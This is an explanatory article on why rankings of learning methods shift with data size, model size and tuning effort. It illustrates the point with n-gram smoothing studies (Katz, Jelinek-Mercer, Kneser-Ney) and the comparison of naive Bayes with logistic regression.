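# Why rankings of machine-learning methods change with training-set size, model size and tuning effort, and how to design comparisons that show it

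## What does it mean for one learning method to beat another?

In machine learning, programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An engineer runs a learning method on data to get a trained model, such as a spam filter or a chatbot. Usually several methods could do the job, so researchers compare them. They train one model with method A and another with method B, score both on the same test and report which did better. "Method" here means whatever differs between the two sides. It may be the learning algorithm, the architecture (internal layout) of a neural network, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network during training) or the choice of training data.

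Most comparisons of learning methods use one training-set size, one model size and one amount of tuning, and the winner can change when any of these changes.

People use rankings of machine-learning methods to choose between them, plan large training runs and measure AI progress. Researchers with a new problem often try several methods on a small sample and keep the best one. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a study of how performance grows with data, found that an automatic version of this routine picked the best method less often when the candidates' ranking tended to change as data grew. Laboratories use small runs to plan large ones. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that the runs behind released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and about 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over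 later periods. Part of the rest paid for experiments to find out which ideas work. Analysts of AI progress express a new method's advantage as the factor by which it reduces the computing needed for a given ability. That factor may itself depend on how much computing one uses, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains.

### Data, models and loss

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts until the model fits the examples. A model that fits those examples may still predict poorly on new ones, so experimenters keep some data out of training. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) describes the usual three-way split. Experimenters use the training set to fit the parameters and the validation set (which the textbook calls the "development set") to choose between versions of the model. They use the test set only once,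 or a very few times, at the end, because anyone who checks the test score after every change will start to favour changes that happen to suit that test set. "Held-out data" means both validation and test data.

The main example will be language models, which assign a probability to each possible next word of a text. The oldest practical kind, the n-gram model, gets its probabilities by counting sequences of n consecutive words, where n is the model order. A bigram model (order 2) predicts from one preceding word, and a trigram model (order 3) from two. Counts are sparse even at low orders. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, of which 29,066 are distinct. That allows about 844 million different pairs, so nearly all pairs have a count of zero. Smoothing methods move some probability from sequences that occurred to sequences that did not. The counterpart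 of model order in a neural network is model size, the number of parameters. Neural models usually work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. For language models it is nearly always cross-entropy, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, averaged over the test text. Suppose the text is "blue sky". Model A gives "blue" a probability of 1/4 and then "sky" a probability of 1/2, so its losses are 2 bits and 1 bit, an average of 1.5 bits per word. Model B gives them 1/2 and 1/16, so its losses are 1 bit and 4 bits, an average of 2.5. Lower is better, so A wins, although B did better on the first word. If either model had given "sky" a probability of zero, its loss would have been infinite, which is why n-gram models need smoothing. Chen and Goodman took this average as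 "the performance of a method" in their 1996 paper *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*. Earlier smoothing studies had typically compared two methods at a single data size.

Papers also report cross-entropy in nats or as perplexity. Natural logarithms give nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits, so models A and B have perplexities of about 2.8 and 5.7. Jurafsky and Martin report perplexities of 962, 170 and 109 (roughly 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits) for models of order 1, 2 and 3, all built from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. They caution that perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, and that a lower perplexity does not guarantee a better speech recogniser or translator.

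### Settings and chance

Hyperparameters are settings the experimenter chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Tuning means training the model under several hyperparameter configurations and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. The tuning budget is the number of configurations tried, or the amount of computation used to try them.

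Chance also affects the result, because a neural network starts from random parameters and goes through its data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), for example, splits one master seed into separate seeds for dividing the data, sampling hyperparameters (including each trial's starting parameters) and the remaining randomness of training. It derives new seeds for every architecture and every run.

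### Performance as a function

With these pieces one can write down what an experiment on method A measures. The experimenter draws d training examples, tries b hyperparameter configurations on models of size m, keeps the model with the lowest validation loss and computes that model's loss on the test set. Call the result

L(A; d, m, b, r),

where r stands for everything that chance decided along the way. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, work with a more detailed version of this model. They treat a benchmark score as one draw of a random variable, and they count the hyperparameter search among the sources of randomness.

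When r is omitted, L(A; d, m, b) denotes the average over chance. Plotting this average against d gives the method's learning curve, which *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines as the expected loss over all training sets of a given size. The paper adds that the best hyperparameters can depend strongly on d, so tuning once and keeping the settings can produce a worse curve than retuning at each d.

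The comparison of A with B is then the difference

Δ(d, m, b) = L(A; d, m, b) − L(B; d, m, b).

A negative Δ favours A. "A is better than B" means that Δ is negative over some range of data sizes, model sizes and budgets, though few papers state the range. A single experiment estimates Δ at one value each of d, m and b, with one random draw of r for each method, so chance also affects the result. If Δ changes sign within the range, the ranking reverses at the point where Δ equals zero, called the crossing point.

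Two methods compared at the same b can use different settings. Many researchers give every competitor identical hyperparameters to be fair, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this favours whichever competitor the settings happen to suit. When they trained a 125-million-parameter network on two versions of one text collection, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of the versions. They propose judging each version by its loss under its own best settings, which L measures as far as the budget allows.

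Can one experiment ever be enough? It can if Δ barely moves. A common formula for neural language models, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also use, makes the loss a sum of three terms:

L = E + a/m^α + c/d^β.

A formula of this kind, fitted to results at several sizes, is called a scaling law. E is the irreducible error, the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, and the other constants depend on the method. Δ may keep the same sign at all sizes or pass through zero, depending on those constants. The sizes m and d can vary independently. Their ratio, measured in training tokens per parameter, is the data-to-model ratio. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended a ratio of about 20, which researchers call the Chinchilla ratio after the model they trained.

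*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports both cases from one set of experiments. It expresses the gain of one method over another as a function of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a run, which grows with the product of m and d. For a bundle of refinements to the transformer (the architecture behind current language models), the gain stayed almost constant as compute grew, so one measurement would have described it well. The transformer's gain over the LSTM, an older architecture that processes text one word at a time, grew with compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. It won at both levels, so the gap grew but the ranking did not reverse. A single measurement of each comparison could not have shown which one had the constant gain.

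One way to average Δ over the range is to compare the areas under the two learning curves. Viering and Loog point out that this popular summary treats all data sizes as equally likely and cannot show that the curves cross. Some statistical tools require a constant order. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), for example, defines one of its measures of benchmark reliability only for groups of methods whose true ranking is the same at every training size. A comparison made for a particular use can require less. Wang and colleagues want the sign of the difference between two data sets, measured on a small model, to match its sign on the large model after full tuning, so only two points of the range matter.

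### Reversal, tuning artefact or noise

Researchers often use small runs of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, to decide which methods to try in expensive runs. *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (2026) warns that the ranking of methods may change with more training time, another seed or another machine. These are different kinds of failure, but they look the same in a results table, where one method leads in the top row and the other in the bottom row. The invented numbers below, all in bits per word, show three ways this can happen.

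In the first table, both methods had 50 tuning trials at every data size. Each figure is an average over many seeds and is accurate to about 0.03.

| Training words | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8.10 | 8.60 | −0.50 |
| 10 million | 7.40 | 7.50 | −0.10 |
| 100 million | 7.00 | 6.70 | +0.30 |

This is a real ranking reversal, because the difference moves steadily in one direction and ends far outside the error. If the difference follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale between the last two rows, the two methods tie at about 18 million words. Such reversals are common enough to matter. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression, a simple classifier, with decision trees, a more flexible one, in which the learning curves crossed on 15 of 36 data sets.

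The next table gives the number of tuning trials in brackets.

| Training words | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8.10 (50) | 8.30 (50) | −0.20 |
| 100 million | 7.00 (2) | 6.90 (50) | +0.10 |
| 100 million, after more tuning of A | 6.70 (50) | 6.90 (50) | −0.20 |

The apparent reversal in the second row comes from unequal tuning and disappears once A gets the same 50 trials as B, but someone who stops at that row will report it. When published tables leave out the bracketed numbers, as they often do, readers can't tell that the tuning was unequal.

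Even when two methods get the same tuning budget, the size of that budget can also change which one wins. In *Show Your Work*, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression and a convolutional neural network to classify the sentiment of sentences, using 50 random configurations for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected validation accuracy when fewer than 10 configurations were tried, and the network did when more were tried. They conclude that a reproducible claim about which model is best must account for the budget.

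The same tuning budget can bring one model closer to its best than another. Lourie and colleagues drew configurations at random and found that 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss for models of 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models of 134 million. At least one of four random trials would therefore get that close about 28% of the time with the small model and about 73% of the time with the large one. A method that needs careful settings could thus trail among small models and lead among large ones because four trials were too few for the small ones. By the definition above, that is a reversal at a budget of four, and it would disappear at a budget of several hundred. Comparing the methods at their best requires raising b until their order stops changing, which may take more trials than it takes for the scores to level off. In the continuous-control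 tasks of *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), most of the improvement in score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to approach the ranking at 200 trials.

In the last table, both methods had the same tuning, and each row shows A − B for one pair of runs at each data size.

| Pair of runs | 1 million words | 100 million words |
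|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| 2 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| 4 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| 5 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| Average | −0.002 | +0.002 |

A researcher who ran only the first pair would see A ahead with little data and B ahead with a lot. The other four pairs show that this is noise, because the sign of the difference changes from run to run at both sizes and the averages are close to zero. Real differences between methods are often no larger than this noise. Bouthillier and colleagues found that chance variation in benchmark scores is about as large as the typical published improvement, so the number of repeated runs matters.

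*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* compared single hyperparameter configurations, good and bad alike, and found that scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of cases, or 83% without outlying configurations. Bouthillier and colleagues found that hyperparameter search caused only about as much variation as random starting parameters, but they compared the winners of complete searches of up to 200 trials, and thorough tuning removes most bad configurations. When a researcher tries only a handful of configurations, the bad ones remain, so the result of a comparison may depend more on which settings were tried than on the seed.

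More runs reduce noise, and tuning every method equally and sufficiently removes reversals caused by poor or unequal tuning, but a real reversal remains after both. Without these checks, a change of winner is hard to interpret. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann (2026) compared algorithms for detecting unusual data points while varying the data sets, evaluation metric, hyperparameters and seeds. Most of the algorithms came first under at least one combination.

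## How did n-gram language models show that rankings depend on data size and model order?

In the 1990s speech recognisers relied on n-gram models, and their builders could choose among many smoothing methods. Stanley Chen and Joshua Goodman, both at Harvard University when they began, compared the most widely used ones in a 1996 conference paper, an expanded report in 1998 and a journal article in 1999. As far as they knew, no earlier study of smoothing had systematically varied the amount of training text or tuned the methods by automatic search. They found that several rankings changed with data size and model order, but one family of methods performed best under every condition they tested.

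### From counts to probabilities

A bigram model estimates the probability that word w follows word v from two counts:

p(w | v) = c(v, w) / c(v).

Here c(v, w) is the number of times the pair occurs in the training text, and c(v) is the number of times v occurs. Chen and Goodman illustrate this with a training text of three sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". One sentence in three starts with "John", and "read" always follows "John". "A" follows "read" two times in three, "book" follows "a" half the time, and "book" ends the sentence half the time. So "John read a book" gets a probability of 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 0.06. "Cher read a book" gets zero, because "read" never follows "Cher" in the training text. A speech recogniser with this model could never output that sentence, however clearly someone spoke it.

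The simplest remedy is to add one to the count of every possible pair. With the 11 distinct words of the example, "John read a book" then gets a probability of about 0.0001 and "Cher read a book" about 0.00003. These figures are more believable, but the method gives the same probability to every word that never followed a given word in training. If neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurred, it rates them equally likely, although "the" is far more common than "thou". Better methods therefore combine the bigram model with a unigram model p(w), which depends only on how common w is.

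### Three smoothing methods

Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer proposed in 1980 to take a weighted average of the two models:

p(w | v) = λ · c(v, w)/c(v) + (1 − λ) · p(w).

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. It should be close to 1 if v occurs thousands of times, because the pair counts are then reliable, and lower if v occurs only once. There is rarely enough text to fit a separate λ for every v, so researchers group words with similar counts into buckets and fit one λ per bucket. They have to fit these weights on text not used for the counts, because λ = 1 always fits the training text best.

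Slava Katz's method, from 1987, uses the unigram model only for pairs that never occurred. If a pair occurred r times, then

p(w | v) = d_r · r/c(v) when r is above zero,
p(w | v) = α(v) · p(w) when r is zero.

The discount ratio d_r is below 1 for small counts and exactly 1 above some limit, so large counts stay as they are. The discounts free some probability for the unseen pairs, and α(v) is the factor that makes everything sum to one. Katz derived d_r from the Good-Turing estimate, which treats a pair seen r times as if it had occurred

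r* = (r + 1) · n_{r+1}/n_r

times, where n_r is the number of different pairs with a count of exactly r. Suppose 100,000 pairs occur once, 30,000 twice and 15,000 three times. A pair seen once then counts as 2 × 30,000/100,000 = 0.6 occurrences and a pair seen twice as 3 × 15,000/30,000 = 1.5. The ratio d_r is roughly r*/r, so about 0.6 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second. Katz suggested a limit of 5. Chen and Goodman found that higher limits worked better and used the highest one that still gave sensible ratios.

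Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney's method, from 1995, subtracts a fixed discount D, between 0 and 1, from every nonzero count. In the form that Chen and Goodman's experiments mostly used, it is

p(w | v) = max(c(v, w) − D, 0)/c(v) + D · N(v)/c(v) · q(w).

N(v) is the number of different words that follow v, so the method subtracts a total of D · N(v) after v. The second term redistributes that total according to q(w). With the invented counts above, Kneser and Ney's formula for the discount, D = n_1/(n_1 + 2n_2), gives 0.625.

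The new idea is q(w), which replaces the ordinary unigram model. It is the number of different words that come before w, divided by the number of different word pairs in the text. If "Francisco" is frequent in a corpus but always follows "San", an ordinary unigram model would make it a likely guess after other words too. Its q is tiny because only one word precedes it, and the count of the pair "San Francisco" already covers its use after "San".

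In a trigram model, v stands for the two preceding words, and a smoothed bigram model replaces p(w) or q(w). Higher-order models follow the same pattern. Katz smoothing is a backoff method, meaning it uses the lower-order model only for sequences with a count of zero. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing and the Kneser-Ney formula above are interpolated, meaning they use the lower-order model in every probability. This difference helps explain the results.

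### Earlier comparisons and a better design

Katz compared his method with two others using one training corpus and 100 test sentences. For trigram models he reported a perplexity of 88, against 89 for Jelinek-Mercer and 91 for a method by Arthur Nádas, and he concluded that his own did at least as well. A 1% difference in perplexity is about 0.014 bits per word. Chen and Goodman later estimated that a single measurement of Katz smoothing against a reference method varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.015 bits, so Katz's lead over Jelinek-Mercer could easily have been due to chance. Katz also did not specify how the Jelinek-Mercer model grouped its weights, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

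Such narrow comparisons were normal at the time. Chen and Goodman describe a 1997 study by Ney, Sven Martin and Frank Wessel as perhaps the most complete before their own. It tried several methods at three training-set sizes but took all its text from one source.

Their own final design used four corpora:

- the Brown corpus, one million words from varied sources
- Switchboard, three million words of telephone conversation
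- Broadcast News, 130 million words of television and radio transcripts
- North American Business news, about 243 million words of newspaper and news agency text, with the *Wall Street Journal* as the main source

Training sets started at about 100 sentences and grew as far as each corpus allowed, which for the business news was about 10 million sentences. Each corpus kept the same vocabulary at every training size, so that scores at different sizes were comparable. The experiments included bigram and trigram models on all four corpora, and models of order 4 and 5 on the business news.

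Each training text was followed by three held-out segments of 2,500 sentences each, two for setting hyperparameters and one for testing. All training sizes shared these segments. The pair admit that this is unrealistic for small training sets, since someone with 100 training sentences would not have 5,000 more for tuning. It may also favor Jelinek-Mercer, which can have hundreds of weights to fit, but the effect is small. Using much smaller held-out sets made Jelinek-Mercer worse by up to 0.03 bits per word and changed the results of a version of Kneser-Ney with about 10 hyperparameters by less than 0.005 bits per word.

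They tuned each method separately for each training set, using an automatic procedure called Powell's search. To limit the computation, they first varied one hyperparameter at a time on three training sets and fixed those that hardly affected the score. A badly chosen value for one of the others worsened the score by between several hundredths of a bit and more than a bit per word. The best smoothing method typically beat a mediocre one by only about 0.2 bits, so a bad setting could matter several times more than the choice of method. The best values also changed with the size of the training set, which made the retuning necessary.

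In the 1996 paper, Chen and Goodman found it impractical to run the search on more than 50,000 sentences for Katz smoothing and one other method, so they extrapolated those settings by hand. This is a weakness because the crossing point they later reported for Katz and Jelinek-Mercer is at about that size or larger. The 1998 and 1999 versions describe an automatic search in every experiment, so poor tuning is a much less likely explanation for the crossing.

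### Which rankings reversed

Jelinek-Mercer beat Katz on small training sets and lost to it on large ones. For trigram models on Broadcast News and the business news, the ranking switched at about 50,000 to 100,000 sentences, or roughly one to two million words. For bigram models, it generally switched with less data. Two researchers could therefore have run the same careful experiment, one with half a million words and the other with ten million, and recommended different methods.

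Several other pairs of methods also reversed order. The table includes two more methods, absolute discounting and Witten-Bell smoothing. Absolute discounting subtracts D from each nonzero count, as Kneser-Ney does, but keeps the ordinary lower-order model. Witten-Bell gives the lower-order model more weight when many different words have followed the preceding words in the training data. The baseline is Jelinek-Mercer with a single weight for each model order.

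| Comparison | Winner with little text | Winner with much text |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinek-Mercer or Katz | Jelinek-Mercer | Katz |
| Absolute discounting, interpolated or backoff | interpolated | backoff |
| Jelinek-Mercer weights fitted on held-out text, or by leaving out one training word at a time | held-out text | leaving one out, slightly |
| Witten-Bell (backoff) or the baseline | baseline | Witten-Bell |
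| Witten-Bell, backoff or interpolated | backoff | backoff |
| Kneser-Ney or modified Kneser-Ney | modified | modified |
| Modified Kneser-Ney or any other kind of smoothing | modified Kneser-Ney | modified Kneser-Ney |

The third row corrects a result that Chen and Goodman published in 1996. They reported then that the leave-one-out version did significantly worse, but they had lacked the time to run it on more than 50,000 sentences. Two years later, with results from larger training sets, they noted in a footnote that the earlier experiments had stopped before the crossing point.

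Model order changed the rankings too. At orders 4 and 5, Katz smoothing did about as well as the baseline or worse, except on the largest training sets, while Jelinek-Mercer beat the baseline at every size. The 1996 paper reports a case in which both conditions had to be right. A method by Kenneth Church and William Gale, which applies the Good-Turing estimate separately to groups of pairs with similar expected frequency, did poorly except for bigram models with large training sets, where it came first. (This was the other method with extrapolated settings, so its lead over Katz smoothing is less certain than the later results.)

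The benefit of a higher model order also depended on data size. Trigram models were substantially better than bigram models only on larger training sets. The advantage of 5-gram models over trigram models kept growing with the data and passed 0.2 bits per word at several million sentences.

The last rows of the table show that rankings can also be stable. Kneser-Ney beat every other kind of smoothing on all four corpora, at every training size and every order from 2 to 5. Modified Kneser-Ney, a variant by Chen and Goodman with separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more, beat the original throughout, though by less on very large training sets. For trigram models, the modified version's lead over the baseline reached about 0.25 bits per word.

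### Why Katz and Jelinek-Mercer change places

To explain the crossing, Chen and Goodman broke the test score into parts. Cross-entropy is an average over the words of the test text, so it is possible to group those words by how often the sequence ending in each of them occurred in training. If H_r is the contribution of sequences with a training count of r, then

H = H_0 + H_1 + H_2 + ...

A model can do badly on a group for two reasons. It may give the group as a whole too much or too little probability, or it may divide the probability badly among the sequences in the group. To separate these, let C_r be the number of test sequences with training count r, and M_r the number that the model expects, found by adding up the probabilities it gives to all such sequences throughout the test text. In a good model the ratio M_r/C_r is close to 1. Rescaling the model's probabilities to make it exactly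 1 gives a corrected score H*_r, which depends only on how the model divides probability within the group. With W words of test text, the two scores are related by

H_r = H*_r − (C_r/W) · log2(M_r/C_r).

If a fifth of the test sequences occurred once in training and the model predicts 20% too many of them, the last term lowers the score for this group by 0.2 × log2(1.2), or about 0.05 bits. But the extra probability has to come from other groups, whose scores get worse.

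They ran this analysis on the business news with training sets of about 750,000 and 75 million words. They used a large test set of 10 million words because few sequences have any given high count.

Katz smoothing gave close to the right total probability to both rare and frequent sequences. Jelinek-Mercer gave far too much to sequences with low counts and too little to those with high counts, because its discount is proportional to the count. With a weight of 0.8, it takes 0.2 from a count of 1 and 4 from a count of 20, before the lower-order model adds a little back. The ideal discount, meaning the average discount at each count that would make M_r equal to C_r, rose quickly over the first few counts and then levelled off. The tuned discounts of modified Kneser-Ney have the same shape. For trigram models on about 30,000 sentences of Switchboard, typical values would be about 0.9 for a count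 of one, 1.5 for two and 2.1 for anything higher.

No weight can make a proportional discount fit a curve like that. A weight of 0.9 takes a reasonable 2 from a count of 20 but only 0.1 from a count of 1. The mismatch adds substantially to the model's loss on common sequences. If the right value for a count of 20 is 18 and the model uses 16, each occurrence in the test text adds log2(18/16), or about 0.17 bits, to the loss.

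The ranking was different among sequences with low but nonzero counts, where Katz smoothing was one of the two worst methods. Suppose "burnish the" and "burnish thou" each occurred once. Katz smoothing gives them equal probabilities, because a backoff method doesn't use the lower-order model once a pair has occurred. Jelinek-Mercer gives "burnish the" a higher probability, since "the" is more common. This helps because a single occurrence is weak evidence. After 20 occurrences, the count is strong evidence by itself, and Jelinek-Mercer was among the worst methods for such frequent sequences. Chen and Goodman hypothesized that its discounts varied too much from one frequent sequence to another.

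Overall, Jelinek-Mercer was better on rare sequences and Katz on frequent ones, so which method wins depends on how much of the test score comes from each kind. In an invented example, Jelinek-Mercer uses 0.06 fewer bits than Katz on every test word in the rare group, and Katz uses 0.04 fewer on every other word. If 60% of the words are in the rare group, Jelinek-Mercer leads by 0.6 × 0.06 − 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.02 bits per word. If only 30% are, Katz leads by 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.01 bits per word. They tie at 40%. More training text moves words from the rare group to the frequent one, so the lead can change even though the methods work exactly as before. This is one of several ways learning curves can cross.

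Raising the model order has the opposite effect to adding training data. A text contains fewer repeated word triples than repeated pairs, so a trigram model has more rare sequences to handle than a bigram model trained on the same data. This is why Katz smoothing needed more text to overtake Jelinek-Mercer with trigrams than with bigrams in the experiments.

The rare group also shrinks slowly. With 10 million sentences of training text, trigrams that had never occurred in training still contributed about 40% of the baseline trigram model's cross-entropy. (They made up a smaller share of the words, because an unseen trigram adds more bits to the cross-entropy than a seen one.) Kneser-Ney kept its lead because rare and unseen sequences contributed a large share of the cross-entropy at every size in the study, and q(w) made it clearly the best method on those sequences. On frequent sequences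 it was good but unremarkable.

This explanation accounts for the effects of both data size and model order with no further assumptions. It also led to a better method. The measured discounts for counts of one and two were clearly different from those for higher counts, so Chen and Goodman gave modified Kneser-Ney three discounts instead of one, and it performed best on all four corpora. However, the detailed analysis covers only one corpus and two training sizes, and it came after the crossing was already visible, so the explanation could have been made to fit the results.

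### How much was chance

Training an n-gram model involves counting, with no random starting parameters, so results vary by chance mainly because of which text is chosen. To measure this variation, Chen and Goodman repeated some experiments on Switchboard and Broadcast News ten times at each training size, using training and test texts that did not overlap between runs.

On Broadcast News, the baseline's cross-entropy varied between runs by about as much as the smoothing methods differed from each other. The difference between a method and the baseline on the same texts varied far less, because a test segment full of unfamiliar names is hard for every method and a training text close in topic to the test helps them all. In a hypothetical example, the baseline scores 9.10 bits in one run and 8.80 in the next, while Katz smoothing scores 9.00 and 8.71. Both scores fall by about 0.3 bits, but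 Katz's lead only changes from 0.10 to 0.09. Subtracting the baseline's score removes the variation the methods share, and it removes more when their scores rise and fall together more closely.

Most points in the published graphs come from single runs, so their errors are about three times (√10) as large as those of the ten-run averages. A single pair of these points can't distinguish two methods that differ by 0.01 bits. This matters most near a crossing point, where the difference is close to zero, and it limits how precisely we can locate the crossing of Katz and Jelinek-Mercer. The evidence that they cross is much stronger, because the same trend appears over many training sizes and on separate corpora.

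A comparison on a single training set can show a large difference between methods that is really due to a copying error in the data. Katz smoothing, absolute discounting and standard Kneser-Ney did much worse at 30,000 sentences of Switchboard than at neighbouring sizes, while Jelinek-Mercer, the baseline and modified Kneser-Ney did not. Chen and Goodman traced this to a long passage that appeared twice in the training text, which turned many counts of one into counts of two. Katz smoothing sets its discounts from how many sequences have each low count, so its discounts did not suit the test text. Standard Kneser-Ney's discount was tuned on held-out text, but the method still suffered because it has only one discount and this training set needed several that were unusually far apart.

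Models with lower cross-entropy also tended to make fewer errors in speech recognition. Chen and Goodman built 20 trigram models for a speech recogniser, using four smoothing methods at five training sizes. Word error rate rose almost linearly with cross-entropy, by about 5.4 percentage points per bit, so the 0.2-bit gap between the best method and a mediocre one corresponded to about one point.

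### Where Kneser-Ney's lead narrowed

Kneser-Ney won consistently under the conditions the study tested, but these did not include some that later became common. One is heavy pruning, in which engineers delete most of the stored sequences to make a model small enough to use. Chen and Goodman tried a mild form, deleting sequences that occurred only once or twice. The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same, but for trigram models, modified Kneser-Ney's lead over the baseline fell from about 0.25 bits to at most 0.15.

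Harsher pruning reversed the ranking. Chelba (2017) reported in *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* that Kneser-Ney models deteriorated very fast once pruning left less than 10% of the original model. In a voice-search system, replacing Kneser-Ney with Katz smoothing improved the word error rate by 10%. The feature that made Kneser-Ney the best method for full models may explain this. Kneser-Ney can give "Francisco" a very low q because the pair "San Francisco" is in the model. If pruning deletes a pair like that, only the low q remains, and the model underestimates a common phrase.

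Very large training sets were the other new condition. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained n-gram models on up to about two trillion words and word pieces, thousands of times more than the largest training set in the Harvard study. They introduced a crude method, which they named stupid backoff. Brants, Dean and colleagues (2008) set out the rule in a patent application with the same title as the paper. If a sequence occurred in training, its score is the relative frequency of its last word w after the preceding words v, c(v, w)/c(v), with no discount. If it did not, the model drops the first word and multiplies the shorter sequence's score by a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 0.4, for instance, an unseen trigram whose last two words have a relative frequency of 0.01 gets 0.004. These scores do not sum to one, so they have no proper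 cross-entropy, and the researchers instead judged the methods by the quality of the translations they helped to produce.

As the training data grew, stupid backoff approached the quality of Kneser-Ney. This is consistent with the count-by-count analysis, because with enough text, fewer of the sequences that matter are rare or unseen, so less depends on how a method treats them. Chen and Goodman had already seen a similar effect on a smaller scale, where adding a tuned constant to every count was generally much worse than the baseline but had become competitive for bigram models by 10 million sentences.

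Although the gap narrowed, Kneser-Ney remained the strongest method at equal data. But stupid backoff needs only raw counts, while Kneser-Ney also needs discounts and the number of different words that precede each sequence, which take a lot of computation to obtain from so much text. With a fixed amount of computing, researchers therefore often had to choose between training Kneser-Ney on less text and training a cruder method on more.

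## Why can more training data reverse a ranking?

Katz and Jelinek-Mercer smoothing swapped ranks because more text changed the balance between rare and frequent word sequences. Other kinds of methods often swap ranks simply because one learns quickly from few examples but the other performs better with many.

### Two kinds of error

Part of a method's error would remain even with unlimited training data. Some of this error is unavoidable, such as error from wrong labels in the data. The rest comes from the method's restrictions, and statisticians call it approximation error. For example, a method that can only draw a straight line between two classes will never fit a curved boundary.

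The other part, estimation error, arises because the training data are limited. A different sample would have produced a different model, and on average these models do worse than the best one the method could produce. A restrictive method has little to estimate, so it tends to have low estimation error and high approximation error. A flexible method usually has the opposite pattern.

Suppose a restrictive method A and a flexible method B have these error rates after d training examples:

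A: 0.15 + 1/√d
B: 0.10 + 2/√d

The first number in each formula is the floor, the error that remains with unlimited data. The second term is the estimation error, which shrinks as d grows.

| Training examples | A | B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.30 | A |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.20 | tie |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.12 | B |

Someone who compares the methods using only 100 training examples will choose A. If the test set contains 10,000 examples, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.006, so a lead of 0.05 looks reliable, and repeating the experiment will confirm it. Someone who uses only 10,000 training examples will choose B with equal confidence. Both are right for the size they tested, but neither experiment shows that the order changes at 400 training examples.

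The crossing point is where B's lower floor exactly makes up for its higher estimation error, so 0.05 = 1/√d and d = 400. If the floors are E_A and E_B and the numbers above √d are c_A and c_B, then

d = ((c_B − c_A)/(E_A − E_B))².

Because of the square, the crossing point moves to a much larger training-set size when the floors are closer together. If B's floor were 0.14 instead of 0.10, the methods would tie at 10,000 examples. If it were 0.15 or higher, B would never catch up.

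When data is scarce, a method can predict best even if its assumptions are known to be false. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) describes an experiment in which the true model was one of the candidates. The true model predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 examples but not with 100 or 500, where estimating all its parameters added too much variance.

### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, derived how fast two common classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes, approach their lowest achievable error as training data increases. Most researchers then believed that methods like logistic regression, which learn to predict the label directly, were almost always preferable to methods like naive Bayes, which first model what each class looks like.

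A naive Bayes spam filter measures how often each word occurs in spam and in other mail. It treats the words as independent within each class and multiplies their probabilities. Logistic regression gives every word a weight and adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels. Both methods in effect add one number per word and compare the total with a threshold, so they can represent the same decision rules and differ only in how they choose the numbers.

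With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the best rule of this kind. (The proof concerns a version that minimizes classification errors directly.) Naive Bayes also produces a rule of this kind, so its error floor can't be lower. But it may need far fewer examples to get close to its floor. With k features, such as words, that number may be proportional to log k, while for logistic regression it is roughly proportional to k.

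The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each frequency separately. With s examples of a class, the chance that one estimated frequency is wrong by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²s). There are 2k frequencies, so the chance that any of them is that far off is at most

4k·exp(−2ε²s).

For all of them to be within 0.05 with 95% probability, s must be about 1,800 for 100 features and about 2,700 for 10,000. So 100 times as many features require only about 1.5 times as many examples.

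This doesn't prove that the classifications are accurate, because many small errors can add up when the method combines k numbers. Ng and Jordan also had to assume that few examples score close to the threshold. This holds, for instance, if a fixed share of the features is informative and the features are independent within each class. However, with exact independence naive Bayes also has the lowest possible floor, so logistic regression can only match it, not beat it. The ranking reverses only if the independence assumption is wrong enough to raise naive Bayes's floor but accurate enough that naive Bayes still gets close to that floor with few examples.

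The fast start also depends on treating the features separately. In 1975, Efron compared logistic regression with a method that models each class but allows for correlations between all features, and found only a modest difference in efficiency. Ng and Jordan point out that such a method can't estimate its correlations properly until the number of examples is proportional to k.

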